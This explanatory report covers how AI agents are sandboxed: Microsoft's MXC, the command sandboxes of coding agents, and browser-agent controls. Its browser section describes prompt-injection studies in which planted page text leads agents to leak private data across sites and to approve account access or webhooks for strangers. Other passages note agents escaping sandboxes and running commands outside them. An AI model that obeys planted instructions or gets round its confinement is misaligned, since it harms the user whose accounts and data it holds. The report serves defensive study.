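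WSL containers run Linux programs through the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which many developers already use. The underlying feature became generally available shortly before MXC, according to Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026). Developers can copy files in and out of a container, and Microsoft's Defender security software can link a container's file, process and network activity to the host Windows PC.

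Micro-VMs are small virtual machines with their own kernel. Process containers share the Windows kernel with everything else on the PC, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape its container. Microsoft justifies the extra layer with research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly security update fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in November 2026, compared with fewer than 100 in March. Not all of these would help an agent leave a container, but the figures are a reason to run code from strangers in a virtual machine once micro-VMs are ready.

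Isolating an agent more strongly from the computer still doesn't control what it can send over the network. The preview could also run commands in Windows Sandbox, a complete Windows virtual machine that Windows discards after use, and the configuration that Holmwood quotes turned networking on. An agent there couldn't browse the developer's documents, but it could send out any file the developer had given it for the task.

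### Rules that the preview did not enforce

Some rules in a June policy had no effect on some systems. In the notes to the preview code, Microsoft listed three gaps:

- On Windows, a policy couldn't exclude particular paths from a folder that it opened.
- On Windows, a policy couldn't allow or block outgoing connections, or filter them by host.
- On macOS, a policy couldn't send the agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that can inspect or refuse requests.

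The lack of excluded paths matters when a secret is stored with files the agent needs. Many web projects, for example, keep a database password in a settings file next to the code. The developer would want to give the agent access to the project folder except for that file, but in the preview the safe option on Windows was to move the file elsewhere.

The network gap was easier to miss, because the sample policy in the same notes contains the line that forbids outgoing connections. A developer who copied it to Windows could have believed that the agent was offline. Holmwood found at least some Windows code in the preview for both the general network rule and the host lists, although Microsoft listed them as unsupported. Documentation from Varlock, a tool that supplies secrets to programs, still warned in July that MXC didn't enforce host lists on Windows. It recommended sending the agent's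 traffic through Varlock's own proxy instead.

Microsoft also warned that some policies MXC generated were too permissive, and that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. It removed this warning the day before the stable release.

According to the October announcement, a policy can limit access to files and network destinations, but this describes MXC as a whole. The preview came with a similar promise, and host lists did nothing on Windows. Developers who rely on a host list or an excluded path should therefore test whether their installed version blocks a forbidden connection and a forbidden file. In the stable release, micro-VMs are still experimental, and the reports of attempted access that help developers adjust a policy work only for process containers on Windows.

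### Which agents use MXC?

MXC protects the user only from software that has adopted it. Clubic names GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio and Unsloth AI as products that already support it. NVIDIA built OpenShell, its own software for confining agents, on top of MXC and added network and credential controls. Anthropic's Claude Code, Manus, Perplexity and Raycast are still to add support.

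Support for containers can mean that the whole agent runs in one, or only the harness, a plugin or the code that the model writes. GitHub's command-line Copilot uses process containers for generated code. OpenClaw's *Mxc plugin* is a separate package that runs commands in a process container under user-configured policy files. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent runs in the user's session while its tool calls and code can run in containers.

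Such a design can leave the same gap as Claude Code's built-in sandbox. If the harness reads files itself, in a process outside the container, it can still open the tax return. Buyers comparing agents should ask which actions run inside the container, because an agent can support MXC and still run some actions outside it.

The agent's developer usually decides this and writes the policy. The agent workspace had a Windows settings page where the user could deny an agent access to folders. With MXC, home users depend much more on the developer to choose narrow rules or offer settings for them.

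### What administrators can control

Organisations can't rely on every developer to write a strict policy, so Microsoft plans to let them restrict agents themselves, or forbid some altogether, through three existing products. Intune manages the settings of company computers, Entra manages work accounts, and Agent 365 keeps track of an organisation's agents.

The October release did not include Intune policies for MXC. Two days later, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft had promised them "soon" for process containers on Windows 11. According to Clubic, administrators will be able to set their own restrictions independently of the developer's. If a developer gave an agent access to the entire Documents folder, the company using the agent could still block that access.

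Microsoft also promised that Windows would use Entra to distinguish an agent's activity from its user's. At present, when an agent runs under an employee's account, a company's records may show only that the employee opened a file or signed in to a service. With a separate identity, security staff could cut off an agent that had followed a planted instruction and let the employee keep working. Agent 365 would let them watch individual agents and manage their containers. (Windows 365 for Agents, which runs an agent on a cloud PC instead of the employee's computer, is already available.)

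At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft announced controls for agents that employees install without approval. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of a Dark Reading report, administrators can find 60 types of local agent on Windows PCs, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and Microsoft is extending the list to 65. Administrators can also restrict unapproved agents and protect approved ones through Intune and MXC.

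A company needs to find the agents its employees run because adopting MXC is voluntary. An agent that hasn't adopted it runs with the employee's ordinary access, regardless of the company's container policy, so the company has to block that agent or confine it another way. A company that looks only for known products will miss agents that employees have written or modified.

Intune can already turn off WSL containers or restrict developers to approved registries, according to Help Net Security. Registries are the servers from which developers download container images, the ready-made sets of programs that containers start with. The restriction keeps unapproved images off the PC, but it doesn't control which of the developer's files an agent in an approved container can read.

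## How do coding agents confine the commands they run?

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, the text commands a person would type in a terminal to build a website, run its tests or install a library. A harness can ask the user to approve each command, but users tire of answering and stop reading the requests. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before OpenAI built that sandbox, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let all of them run unchecked.

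With a sandbox, the harness can run commands without asking the user unless a command needs access beyond the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes this boundary and the approval policy, which determines when the harness must stop and ask, as separate controls, so a user can turn off Codex's approval prompts and keep its sandbox.

### Seatbelt on macOS

On a Mac, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and the code editor Zed all confine commands with Seatbelt, which comes with macOS. The harness writes a profile that specifies which files a program may read or change, which system calls it may make and whether it may use the network. It then uses a small program called sandbox-exec to start the command under that profile. The kernel then checks each request the command makes against both the profile and the account's permissions.

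Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, but Chrome still uses it, and so do coding agents, because the alternatives suit them badly. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes three alternatives that Cursor's engineers considered. The App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, and a program the agent had written or altered could then have inherited Cursor's trusted status. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs. Virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

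A profile can also restrict requests to other programs. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, Zed's profile blocks the clipboard, audio recording and the macOS services that launch new programs. Claude Code's profile blocks Apple Events, the messages one Mac app sends to control another. Anthropic warns that allowing them lets sandboxed commands start other apps outside the sandbox.

### Bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

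Linux has no single counterpart to Seatbelt, so makers of agents combine several mechanisms.

Bubblewrap runs a command in its own namespaces, a kernel feature that can give a process a different set of files, processes or network connections from the rest of the system. The harness can use this to give the command read-only access to the whole disk, write access to the project folder and no network access.

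Landlock keeps the ordinary view of the disk but restricts which files a process may open or change. A process applies the restrictions to itself before it loads the program the agent requested, and can't remove them afterwards.

Seccomp filters system calls. It can stop a process from opening a network connection, for example, but it can't easily filter calls by the file they refer to, so agents need Bubblewrap or Landlock to restrict access to particular files.

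The combinations differ between agents and change over time. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex as using Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network. Codex now uses Bubblewrap with seccomp and keeps Landlock as a fallback, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp, with Bubblewrap as the fallback. Its users can list files that the agent must not see, and Cursor covers each one with a copy that Landlock makes unreadable. Haugland calls finding and covering these files the slowest part of sandboxing on Linux. Claude Code and Zed use Bubblewrap.

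Claude Code, Cursor and Zed also use their Linux sandboxes on Windows, inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). OpenAI built a native Windows sandbox for Codex that runs commands under one of two extra Windows accounts. A firewall rule blocks one of these accounts from the internet. Windows allows a write only if both the account and an additional security identifier (SID) have permission, and Codex gives that SID write access only to the project and any folders the user adds.

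Unlike Microsoft's agent workspace, Codex's setup program gives its accounts permission to read the user's profile, because Wiesen and colleagues wanted commands to be able to read whatever the user can.

### Which processes inherit the limits?

Every process that a sandboxed command starts has the same limits as the command. If the agent runs a test program that starts Git, and Git starts a script, the limits apply to all three. An agent therefore can't get around a sandbox's file rule by putting the forbidden action in a script. A harness rule that matches a command's text might miss that action.

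Programs that were already running outside the sandbox don't inherit its restrictions. If a sandboxed command can send requests to Docker's background service, the service carries them out with its own, much greater access, which is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. To prevent this, Zed stops sandboxed commands from opening Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. Claude Code can block them on Linux only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter.

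### Consent on desktop Linux

On a Mac, TCC still applies to sandboxed commands. If Seatbelt lets the agent's command read the Documents folder, macOS may still prompt the developer to approve or deny Terminal's access.

Desktop Linux normally has no second check of this kind. As on Windows, a program that the user starts in a terminal can open the tax return without a prompt. Flatpak apps run in their own sandbox and can receive individual files that the user picks in a system window, and many newer desktops ask before an app records the screen. Neither protection stops a coding agent that runs as an ordinary terminal program from reading files directly, so the harness's own rules may be all that keeps the agent out of the user's private files.

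### One command, inside and outside the project

Suppose the agent has fixed the menu and runs the command that builds the website. The build tool writes a new stylesheet to the project folder, then tries to save a cache in a hidden folder elsewhere in the developer's home directory.

1. The harness checks the command against its permission rules and starts it in the sandbox.
2. The command starts the build tool, which inherits the sandbox's limits.
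3. The tool asks to write the stylesheet. The account's permissions and the sandbox both allow it, so the kernel saves the file.
4. The tool asks to write the cache. The account's permissions allow it but the sandbox doesn't, so the kernel refuses. The error is typically "Operation not permitted" on a Mac and "Read-only file system" under Bubblewrap.
5. The harness passes the error to the model, which chooses what to do next.

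The refusal doesn't undo the earlier write, so a command that fails halfway can leave the project partly changed. Models also don't always identify why a command failed. In Cursor's tests, agents kept repeating the failed command until the engineers changed the harness to show which restriction had blocked it.

Claude Code may propose running the whole command again outside the sandbox. In its Manual mode, the user sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. But if the user already has a rule allowing the command, that rule also approves the retry, and the command runs with the user's full access and no prompt. The strict sandbox mode setting turns these retries off.

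Codex asks the user before it goes beyond the project. Cursor first sends the retry to a classifier, a smaller model that judges whether the action looks safe. A separate protection for files outside the project can still require the user's approval. Zed can ask for write access to just the cache folder, either for one action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently.

When a build tool needs a cache folder outside the sandbox, granting access to that folder alone is usually best. Running the tool outside the sandbox would let it change anything in the developer's account. Zed also shows the agent's reason for its request, which helps with honest mistakes. The reason is less helpful after a prompt injection, because the model that wrote it may be following an attacker's text.

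### What the defaults allow

Anthropic, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and Zed document these defaults for sandboxed commands:

| Agent | Can read | Can write | Project's Git data | When it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with the sandbox on and in Manual mode | Nearly the whole computer | The project, added folders and a temporary folder | Writable, except hooks and configuration | Before connecting to a new host or retrying outside the sandbox |
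| Codex | Almost anywhere | The project and temporary folders | Read-only | Before using the internet or writing outside the project |
| Cursor, in Auto-review mode | Almost anywhere, except files the user has hidden | The project and temporary folders | Writable, except hooks and configuration | Mainly when the classifier objects and the agent still wants to proceed |
| Zed | Most of the disk | Open projects and a temporary folder | Read-only | Before using the network, writing elsewhere or leaving the sandbox |

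Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Codex recommends starting in read-only mode in folders without version control, where its edits would be hard to undo.

All four let commands read far more than they may write, because programming tools need libraries, compilers and settings from all over the disk, and reading a file doesn't damage it. But the SSH key to the company's servers is usually readable too. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) said that a hijacked Claude Code couldn't steal SSH keys. According to the current documentation, however, commands can read files containing credentials by default, and Claude Code has no built-in list of such files to block. Unless the user adds rules, the key's protection therefore depends mostly on the limits on network access.

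Those limits apply to the command, but the harness has its own connection to the model. Anthropic notes that, with or without a sandbox, the files Claude reads go to the company or another model provider. If a command prints the SSH key, the harness may send it to the provider along with the rest of the output.

Users can set stricter limits on what agents can read. On 1 October 2026 Cursor added a setting that makes the agent ask before reading files outside the project, though sandboxed commands can still read the system files that common tools need. Codex's permission profiles, still in beta, can block reading across the whole disk except for the project and a minimal set of system folders. Claude Code has a similar setting for the home folder and other places that hold users' files. These settings are better than the defaults for most projects, even if an occasional tool needs an exception.

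The rules about Git data address a different risk. Git hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically, for example before it saves a set of changes. If a sandboxed command could edit a hook, the developer might later run it in an ordinary terminal with full access. Zed and Codex prevent this by making all Git data read-only, which also stops the agent from committing its work inside the sandbox. Claude Code and Cursor protect only the more dangerous Git files. None of these rules covers every file that may run later. Agents need to edit build scripts, for example, so Zed advises users to review the agent's changes.

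Project files can also change the sandbox. In Cursor, a project's sandbox file takes priority over the user's own, but it can't weaken the company's rules or Cursor's fixed protections. Claude Code accepts some project settings that loosen the sandbox but ignores the most dangerous ones, such as turning off all file limits. Developers should therefore check these settings before starting an agent in a downloaded project. Organisations can impose stricter rules centrally in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

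### What a command sandbox leaves out

A sandbox for shell commands may not restrict the agent's other tools, such as Claude Code's file-reading tool. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the file-editing tool needs the user's approval to change a file, but if the user has chosen automatic approval for sandboxed commands, a command can change the same file without a prompt. Cursor's new read setting covers both file tools and commands, which makes such mismatches less likely.

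The command sandbox also doesn't cover local MCP servers, which are programs that give agents tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Claude Code starts these servers with the user's full access, and does the same with command hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points in its work. A server that searches the company's database may need that access, but if its author also gave it file functions, the sandbox wouldn't restrict them.

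Codex also leaves MCP servers, connected apps and browser control to separate rules. It always asks before an MCP tool performs an action that the tool's own description marks as destructive. This works when the description is accurate, but a careless or malicious author could leave out the mark.

Zed's sandbox covers only the terminal and web-fetching tools of Zed's own agent. Another company's agent running inside Zed has to provide its own sandbox. Zed's language servers, which check code as the user edits it, also run outside Zed's sandbox.

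Control of the live desktop is harder to confine than commands are. When Claude clicks and types in other apps, it works on the user's desktop, and the apps act with their own access. Stopping commands from writing outside the project doesn't protect a tax return stored elsewhere if the agent can open a file manager and move it to the bin. Claude Code asks the user for permission to control each app, and on a Mac the TCC permissions for screen recording and control of other apps still apply.

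Users create further exceptions when a tool doesn't work in the sandbox. For instance, Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so a developer may add Docker commands to a list of commands that run outside it. Anthropic recommends listing only the specific command needed, because a rule for all Docker commands exempts everything Docker can do from the sandbox.

Running the whole harness inside a sandbox closes several of these gaps. Anthropic offers a separate program, still in beta, that uses Seatbelt or Bubblewrap to confine all of Claude Code, including its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. The user has to let the sandboxed Claude Code reach Anthropic's servers and write to its settings folder. Some of those settings can start programs in a later session, so Anthropic advises blocking changes to them.

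### Do sandboxes reduce interruptions?

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Cursor reported in February 2026 that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that about a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox.

These are the makers' own figures, and neither company published the number of sessions, the tasks or the method of comparison. They don't show that Claude Code's sandbox works better than Cursor's, because Anthropic counted prompts among its own staff and Cursor counted how often agents stopped. Developers who use a sandbox may also give their agents different work than developers who don't.

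A large reduction in prompts is plausible, since the harness no longer asks about commands that stay inside the boundary. But the reduction is little evidence of safety, because a harness could eliminate prompts entirely by never asking for approval. The case for sandboxes also depends on the boundary stopping serious harm, and on people reading the remaining prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. Neither company reported measuring either effect.

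The figures also predate some current defaults. Cursor made its classifier part of the recommended mode in May 2026, and Claude Code's auto mode now uses one too. Classifiers can reduce prompts further by approving actions in the user's place, but Cursor warns that its classifier can allow calls the user would have blocked. Prompts could therefore drop further because agents have more freedom, without any improvement in the sandbox.

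### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Seatbelt and the Linux mechanisms are process sandboxes, which confine programs that otherwise run normally on the user's computer. Like MXC's process containers, they start quickly but share the computer's kernel. They are convenient mainly because the agent can use the tools and settings the developer already has. A mistake in the harness's policy could still let a command escape.

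A container has its own programs and files. Developers can put the whole harness inside, which confines its file tools and MCP servers along with its commands. On Linux, a container still shares the host's kernel. A container takes more work to prepare because developers have to reinstall the project's tools inside it, and it can't run Mac programs.

OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including Codex's credentials. Keeping the agent's own sandbox inside the container gives more protection, but some containers block the kernel features that Bubblewrap needs. Claude Code has a setting that works around this but considerably weakens the inner sandbox.

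A virtual machine has its own kernel and provides the strongest separation of the three. It normally takes longer to start, uses more memory and keeps the agent away from the developer's usual setup. OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox for Codex partly because the agent had to work on the user's real project with their real tools. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

Docker offers small, ready-made virtual machines for agents, partly to make isolation more convenient. An agent inside one still gets only the settings in the project folder, not the user's personal settings from the host. By default, Docker runs Cursor in these machines without approval prompts ("YOLO mode"). That is reasonable if the machine holds little of value, but neither a container nor a virtual machine protects a project folder that the agent may change.

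A process sandbox that limits reading to the project is probably enough for the menu repair while the developer watches. Anthropic considers its command sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work and tells users who turn off permission prompts to confine the whole harness. A developer who wants an agent to test a stranger's code overnight should use a virtual machine that contains a copy of the project and no personal credentials.

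## What may an agent do inside a browser?

A sandbox around an agent's commands does little to limit what the agent does in a browser. Suppose the developer asks the agent to check the repaired menu on the live website and reply to the customer who reported the fault. The developer's browser is signed in to an email account, a bank and the website's hosting company. If the agent opens one of these sites in that browser, the browser sends the developer's login cookie, and the site treats the agent as the developer.

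### What the same-origin policy separates

Web pages contain scripts, which are small programs that run in the visitor's browser. People constantly visit pages whose scripts they have no reason to trust. The same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading or changing another site's pages.

A page's origin consists of its scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. Two pages in different folders of a site therefore have the same origin. Switching from http to https changes the origin, and so does dropping "www" from the host name.

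Because of this policy, a malicious page can't read the bank's page in another tab or in an iframe, which displays one page inside another. The policy still lets a person copy text from one site and paste it into another, because the person has chosen to move it.

### How an agent crosses the separation

An agent can also copy text between origins, and text on a page can cause it to. The agent reads a page from one origin, keeps the text in its history, and types it into a page from another origin a few steps later. No script on one page has accessed the other, so the browser's same-origin check does not apply.

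In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026. Google's Gemini in Chrome, Anthropic's Claude extension, Perplexity's Comet and the agent mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas all read frames from other origins. Brave's, Microsoft's and Firefox's agents read no frames, even from the same origin. All seven could see pages as the signed-in user saw them. The Claude extension and Atlas's agent mode could also read a password in a field that showed only dots.

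In Atlas, a planted instruction made the agent carry text from one origin to another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found no planted instruction that worked on Gemini, Claude or Comet, but all three could read across origins and type into pages, so their protection depended on the model recognising planted instructions rather than on the browser. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas and moved its features into the ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*.

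*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such leaks happen. In each run, an agent handled private information on a mock site, such as a bank's or pharmacy's. It then did a routine task on a mock version of a site such as Reddit or Google Forms, where the researchers had planted an instruction. They counted a leak only if exactly the targeted information ended up on the second page.

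The results for Atlas add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. For BrowserOS, an open-source browser, running GPT-5.4, the leak rate ranged from 3% to 42% when the second site was Reddit and from 81% to 100% when it was Google Forms, depending on the kind of private information. The rates may be higher on Google Forms because a form is meant to be filled in and the attacker had written all of it.

Wang and colleagues saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained a planted instruction. But when the second page displayed the first in a frame, and the user asked BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page into a text box, private information leaked every time. The agent was arguably doing what the user asked, though a user may not realise that part of a page belongs to another site.

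Wang and colleagues also built a defence, SOPGuard, which labels everything the agent reads with its origin and keeps the label when the agent rewrites the text. If the agent tries to enter labelled text on a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. It eliminated the leaks in their tests and slowed the browser by 2% to 6%. Many useful tasks involve moving information between sites, such as copying an order number from an email into a returns form, so SOPGuard can't refuse every transfer, and its protection depends on users reading its questions.

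### Ways to drive a browser

An agent's reach also depends on how it controls the browser.

| Method | Permission it needs | Signed-in sessions it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Remote debugging, separate profile | A browser started with debugging on | Only those the user opens in that profile |
| Remote debugging, live browser | A Chrome setting, then approval of each connection | Those in the running browser |
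| Extension | Installation, plus access to sites | Those in the profile where the user installed it |
| Agent built into the browser | The browser maker's own settings and prompts | Those in the user's profile |
| Clicks on the screen | The operating system's permissions, such as Screen Recording and Accessibility on a Mac | Those in any browser window it can operate |
| Separate browser in an app or the cloud | Access to the agent's own service | Only those the user opens there |

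Remote debugging lets another program inspect and control Chrome. Developers use it to test websites, and coding agents can do the same. According to Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, malicious software also used it to steal login cookies, and did so more after Chrome strengthened cookie encryption. Since version 136, Chrome has therefore ignored the two startup options for remote debugging when they apply to its default data folder, which holds the user's ordinary profile. A program has to specify another folder, which uses a different encryption key. Chrome for Testing, a version for automated tests, keeps the old behaviour.

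This rule suits the menu repair because the agent can open the website in a fresh profile and click through the menu without access to the developer's bank or email. If the developer signs in to the hosting company in that profile, the agent can use that session too.

Some bugs appear only after the user signs in, so Google later added a way for agents to connect to a browser that is already running. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) describes the safeguards: the user has to turn on the feature in Chrome and approve a dialog each time the agent's tool requests a connection, and Chrome shows a banner during the session. Approval covers the browser, not just one website, so the user should close anything the agent doesn't need before approving.

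**Extensions** run inside the user's ordinary profile. Flowhat (2026) lists the permissions that Anthropic's Claude extension requests, including "scripting" to read pages and "debugger" to click, type and take screenshots. Chrome lets users choose whether an extension can read and change all sites, particular sites, or only the page where they click its icon. Chrome Story's *How to Control Which Sites Chrome Extensions Access* (2026) calls the last option the safest. The debugger permission gives an agent another way to control pages, so users should test whether the site setting also limits an agent that has it.

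Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude's extension was the only agent they tested that ran its own scripts in pages, including in frames from other origins. They therefore advised particular caution with the extension.

When an agent clicks on the screen, the browser treats the clicks as the user's own input. The agent can use every signed-in site it can see, and the checks a browser maker builds for its own agent don't apply.

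**Separate browsers** keep the agent away from the user's existing sessions. OpenAI says the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app has its own sign-ins, so a user who is signed in to a site in Chrome may have to sign in again there. The company also runs a browser for agents on its own servers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser*. Some agents can work either in a separate browser or with the user's existing sessions. In July 2026, Google's Gemini Spark became able to use the signed-in accounts in a person's Chrome, with permission, according to *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026).

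### How Chrome checks its own agent

Chrome's built-in agent, auto browse, uses Google's Gemini model and works in the user's signed-in browser. A user might ask it, for example, to add the ingredients from a recipe site to a supermarket's shopping cart. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several checks on the agent.

1. **Choosing the sites.** The planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions, proposes the sites it needs. A separate gating function decides which ones are relevant, without seeing any untrusted web content. It sorts them into two Agent Origin Sets. The agent can read the recipe site, a read-only origin, and can also click and type at the supermarket, a read-writable origin.
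2. **Filtering the pages.** Chrome gives the planner content only from these origins. If the recipe page has an advertisement in a frame from an unrelated origin, the planner doesn't see it.
3. **Looking for planted instructions.** A classifier checks each page for text that tries to misdirect the agent, and can block actions based on that text.
4. **Reviewing the action.** The planner proposes an action, such as adding flour to the cart. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a page can't give it instructions directly. If it rejects the action, the planner can revise the plan or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.
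5. **Opening a new site.** A variant of the critic decides whether the new site is relevant. If the model has composed the address itself, Chrome allows only known, public addresses, because an invented address could carry private information to the site's owner.
6. **Asking the user.** Chrome asks before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read. The agent is also meant to stop before purchases, payments and messages, and either ask permission or let the user complete the step.

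Some of these checks are fixed rules in ordinary code, while others depend on a model's judgement.

| Check | What decides |
|---|---|
| Which origins are relevant | A model's judgement, at least for new sites |
| Whether an action stays within the chosen origins | A fixed rule |
| Whether an address composed by the model is public | A fixed rule |
| Whether a page contains planted instructions | A model's judgement |
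| Whether an action serves the user's goal | A model's judgement |
| Whether to ask before opening a bank or medical site | A fixed list |
| Whether to ask before using a saved password | Probably a fixed rule, since Chrome handles the password |
| Whether to ask before a purchase or message | Largely a model's judgement |

The agent is less certain to ask for confirmation before purchases and messages than it is for banks. Chrome can check a bank's address against a list, but there is no complete list of buttons that spend money or send a message. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions, and that Google is still improving how well the agent recognises them.

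Parker says the first version of the origin sets tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but not everything it could read. This fits Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding a few weeks later that Gemini in Chrome read frames from other origins. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) again describes limiting the agent to relevant origins but does not say whether Chrome now enforces the read-only set.

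Even complete origin sets wouldn't stop an attack that stays on one permitted site. A product review on the supermarket's site could contain an instruction to buy something else there. The classifier, the critic and the purchase confirmation would have to catch it. The critic should spot a television added to an order for flour, but it may miss a switch to a more expensive brand of flour. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic is right.

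Users can watch the agent's steps in a work log and stop it at any time. For organisations that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium, rules against sending confidential data to other services also apply to agents, and Chrome's history marks pages that an agent opened in the background.

### An agent that approves access for strangers

Confirmation screens don't help if the agent can click the button itself. Many online services show a consent screen when another company's app requests access to a user's account. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on one site could lead an agent to approve such a request on another. The agents ran on browser-use, an open-source framework, with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5.

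In one task, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A short note on the page presented an access request as part of that task. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide gave an outside address for a webhook, which is a standing arrangement for a service to send data to an address. This webhook would send the account's billing events.

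Without an added defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs, approving access in 53 and registering a webhook in 20. In 92 comparison runs with a harmless note, they never attempted it. Hossen calls the agent a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used the authority of the user's session to carry out a request that came from the page.

Hossen tested two defences:

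- **A written instruction.** The agent's prompt stated that only the user's task could authorise an approval, and that page text was untrusted. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved access in 7 of 10 runs. On another version of the pages, which labelled the planted note as untrusted and used standard consent wording, it did so in only 1 of 10. A developer who tested the instruction only on the labelled pages would have greatly overestimated it.
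- **A check at the service.** Before the agent started, the service received a record of what the user's task authorised, and it rejected anything else. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, often more than once, and the service rejected every one. It accepted the action in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for it.

The service compares the details of a request as well as its type. When the user authorised access to one account but the page requested another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong request in all five runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight runs and submitted nothing.

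The 100% success rate doesn't apply to browser agents in general. These agents had none of Chrome's extra checks, and their basic prompt didn't mention security. The rate was also lower with other models and wording. On the labelled pages, without a defence, GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs. A less direct note succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none with GPT-5.4. The 70% rate for the written instruction comes from only 10 runs, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

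The check at the service is convincing because it works even when the model is completely misled, but it is hard to deploy. Hossen ran the service and gave it the correct record of each task. A real service would have to recognise that an agent was using the session and receive the record through a channel that web pages couldn't influence. The check also rejects legitimate setup work if the user hasn't named the address, so the user has to restate the task and include it.

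Blocking the request didn't stop the planted text from influencing the agent's report either. In 49 of the 53 blocked access approvals, the agent's final answer listed approving the access request as a next step for the user, which would give the stranger access.

### The rules of other browser agents

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that, in every permission mode, Claude needs the user's explicit permission to grant an authorisation, change permission settings, enter potentially sensitive information or delete things permanently. Claude may not make purchases, carry out financial trades or create accounts, even with permission.

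The default in the newer side panel is "Automatically approve", in which Claude works without asking about each step while an automated check reviews every action. In "Manually approve", Claude asks the user first, and "Skip all approvals" removes both the questions and the automated check. The guide doesn't explain how actions that always need permission are confirmed in that last mode. Some rules must depend on the model. For example, a fixed rule couldn't enforce the ban on following instructions from emails or web pages, because the software would first have to recognise which text is an instruction.

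Google's cloud version of Gemini is more isolated. By default, it browses in a virtual machine on Google's servers, according to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. When it reaches a sign-in page, it hands the live browser to the user and continues afterwards. A component called the Action Safety Agent compares each consequential action with the user's request and the steps so far. This component is designed to ask before high-impact actions, even on a site the user has set to "Always allow". Fixed rules outside the model limit which addresses Gemini can open or send information to.

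OpenAI's Chrome extension asks the user before interacting with a new website, and users can keep lists of allowed and blocked sites, according to ustack's *Codex Chrome extension*. For public pages and local test sites, ustack recommends first trying the app's own browser, which keeps the agent out of the user's Chrome profile. OpenAI says it stores page text and screenshots that become part of a conversation, but keeps no separate complete record of what the extension does in Chrome.

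| | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in the cloud | OpenAI's Chrome extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sign-ins | Uses those in the Chrome profile | Starts apart from the user's browser | Uses those in the Chrome profile |
| When it asks | Before financial sites and certain actions, or when its check raises a concern | Before high-impact actions | Before interacting with a new website |
| What the user can change | The permission mode and approved sites | Standing permissions and saved logins | Allowed and blocked sites |

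An agent's maker can also change its rules. In August 2026 Anthropic still prohibited Claude from permanently deleting files and messages, but by November it allowed this with explicit permission. Organisations can add their own lists of allowed and blocked sites for Claude, which individual users can't override.

Anthropic reports in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 with its current protections, in internal tests that combined known techniques. This is far below Hossen's rates, but he tested a different Claude model without those protections. Neither set of tests shows how Claude would handle a new technique. Even with a low success rate, some attacks can succeed, because an attacker who plants text on a popular page gets many attempts.

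Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now. Anthropic advises using a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. An agent can't use a session that its profile doesn't have, so this limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The developer could give the agent a profile signed in only to the customer support site. The agent could then check the menu and answer the customer, but a planted instruction could still make it send the wrong reply.

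## Can a website refuse an agent that its user has authorised?

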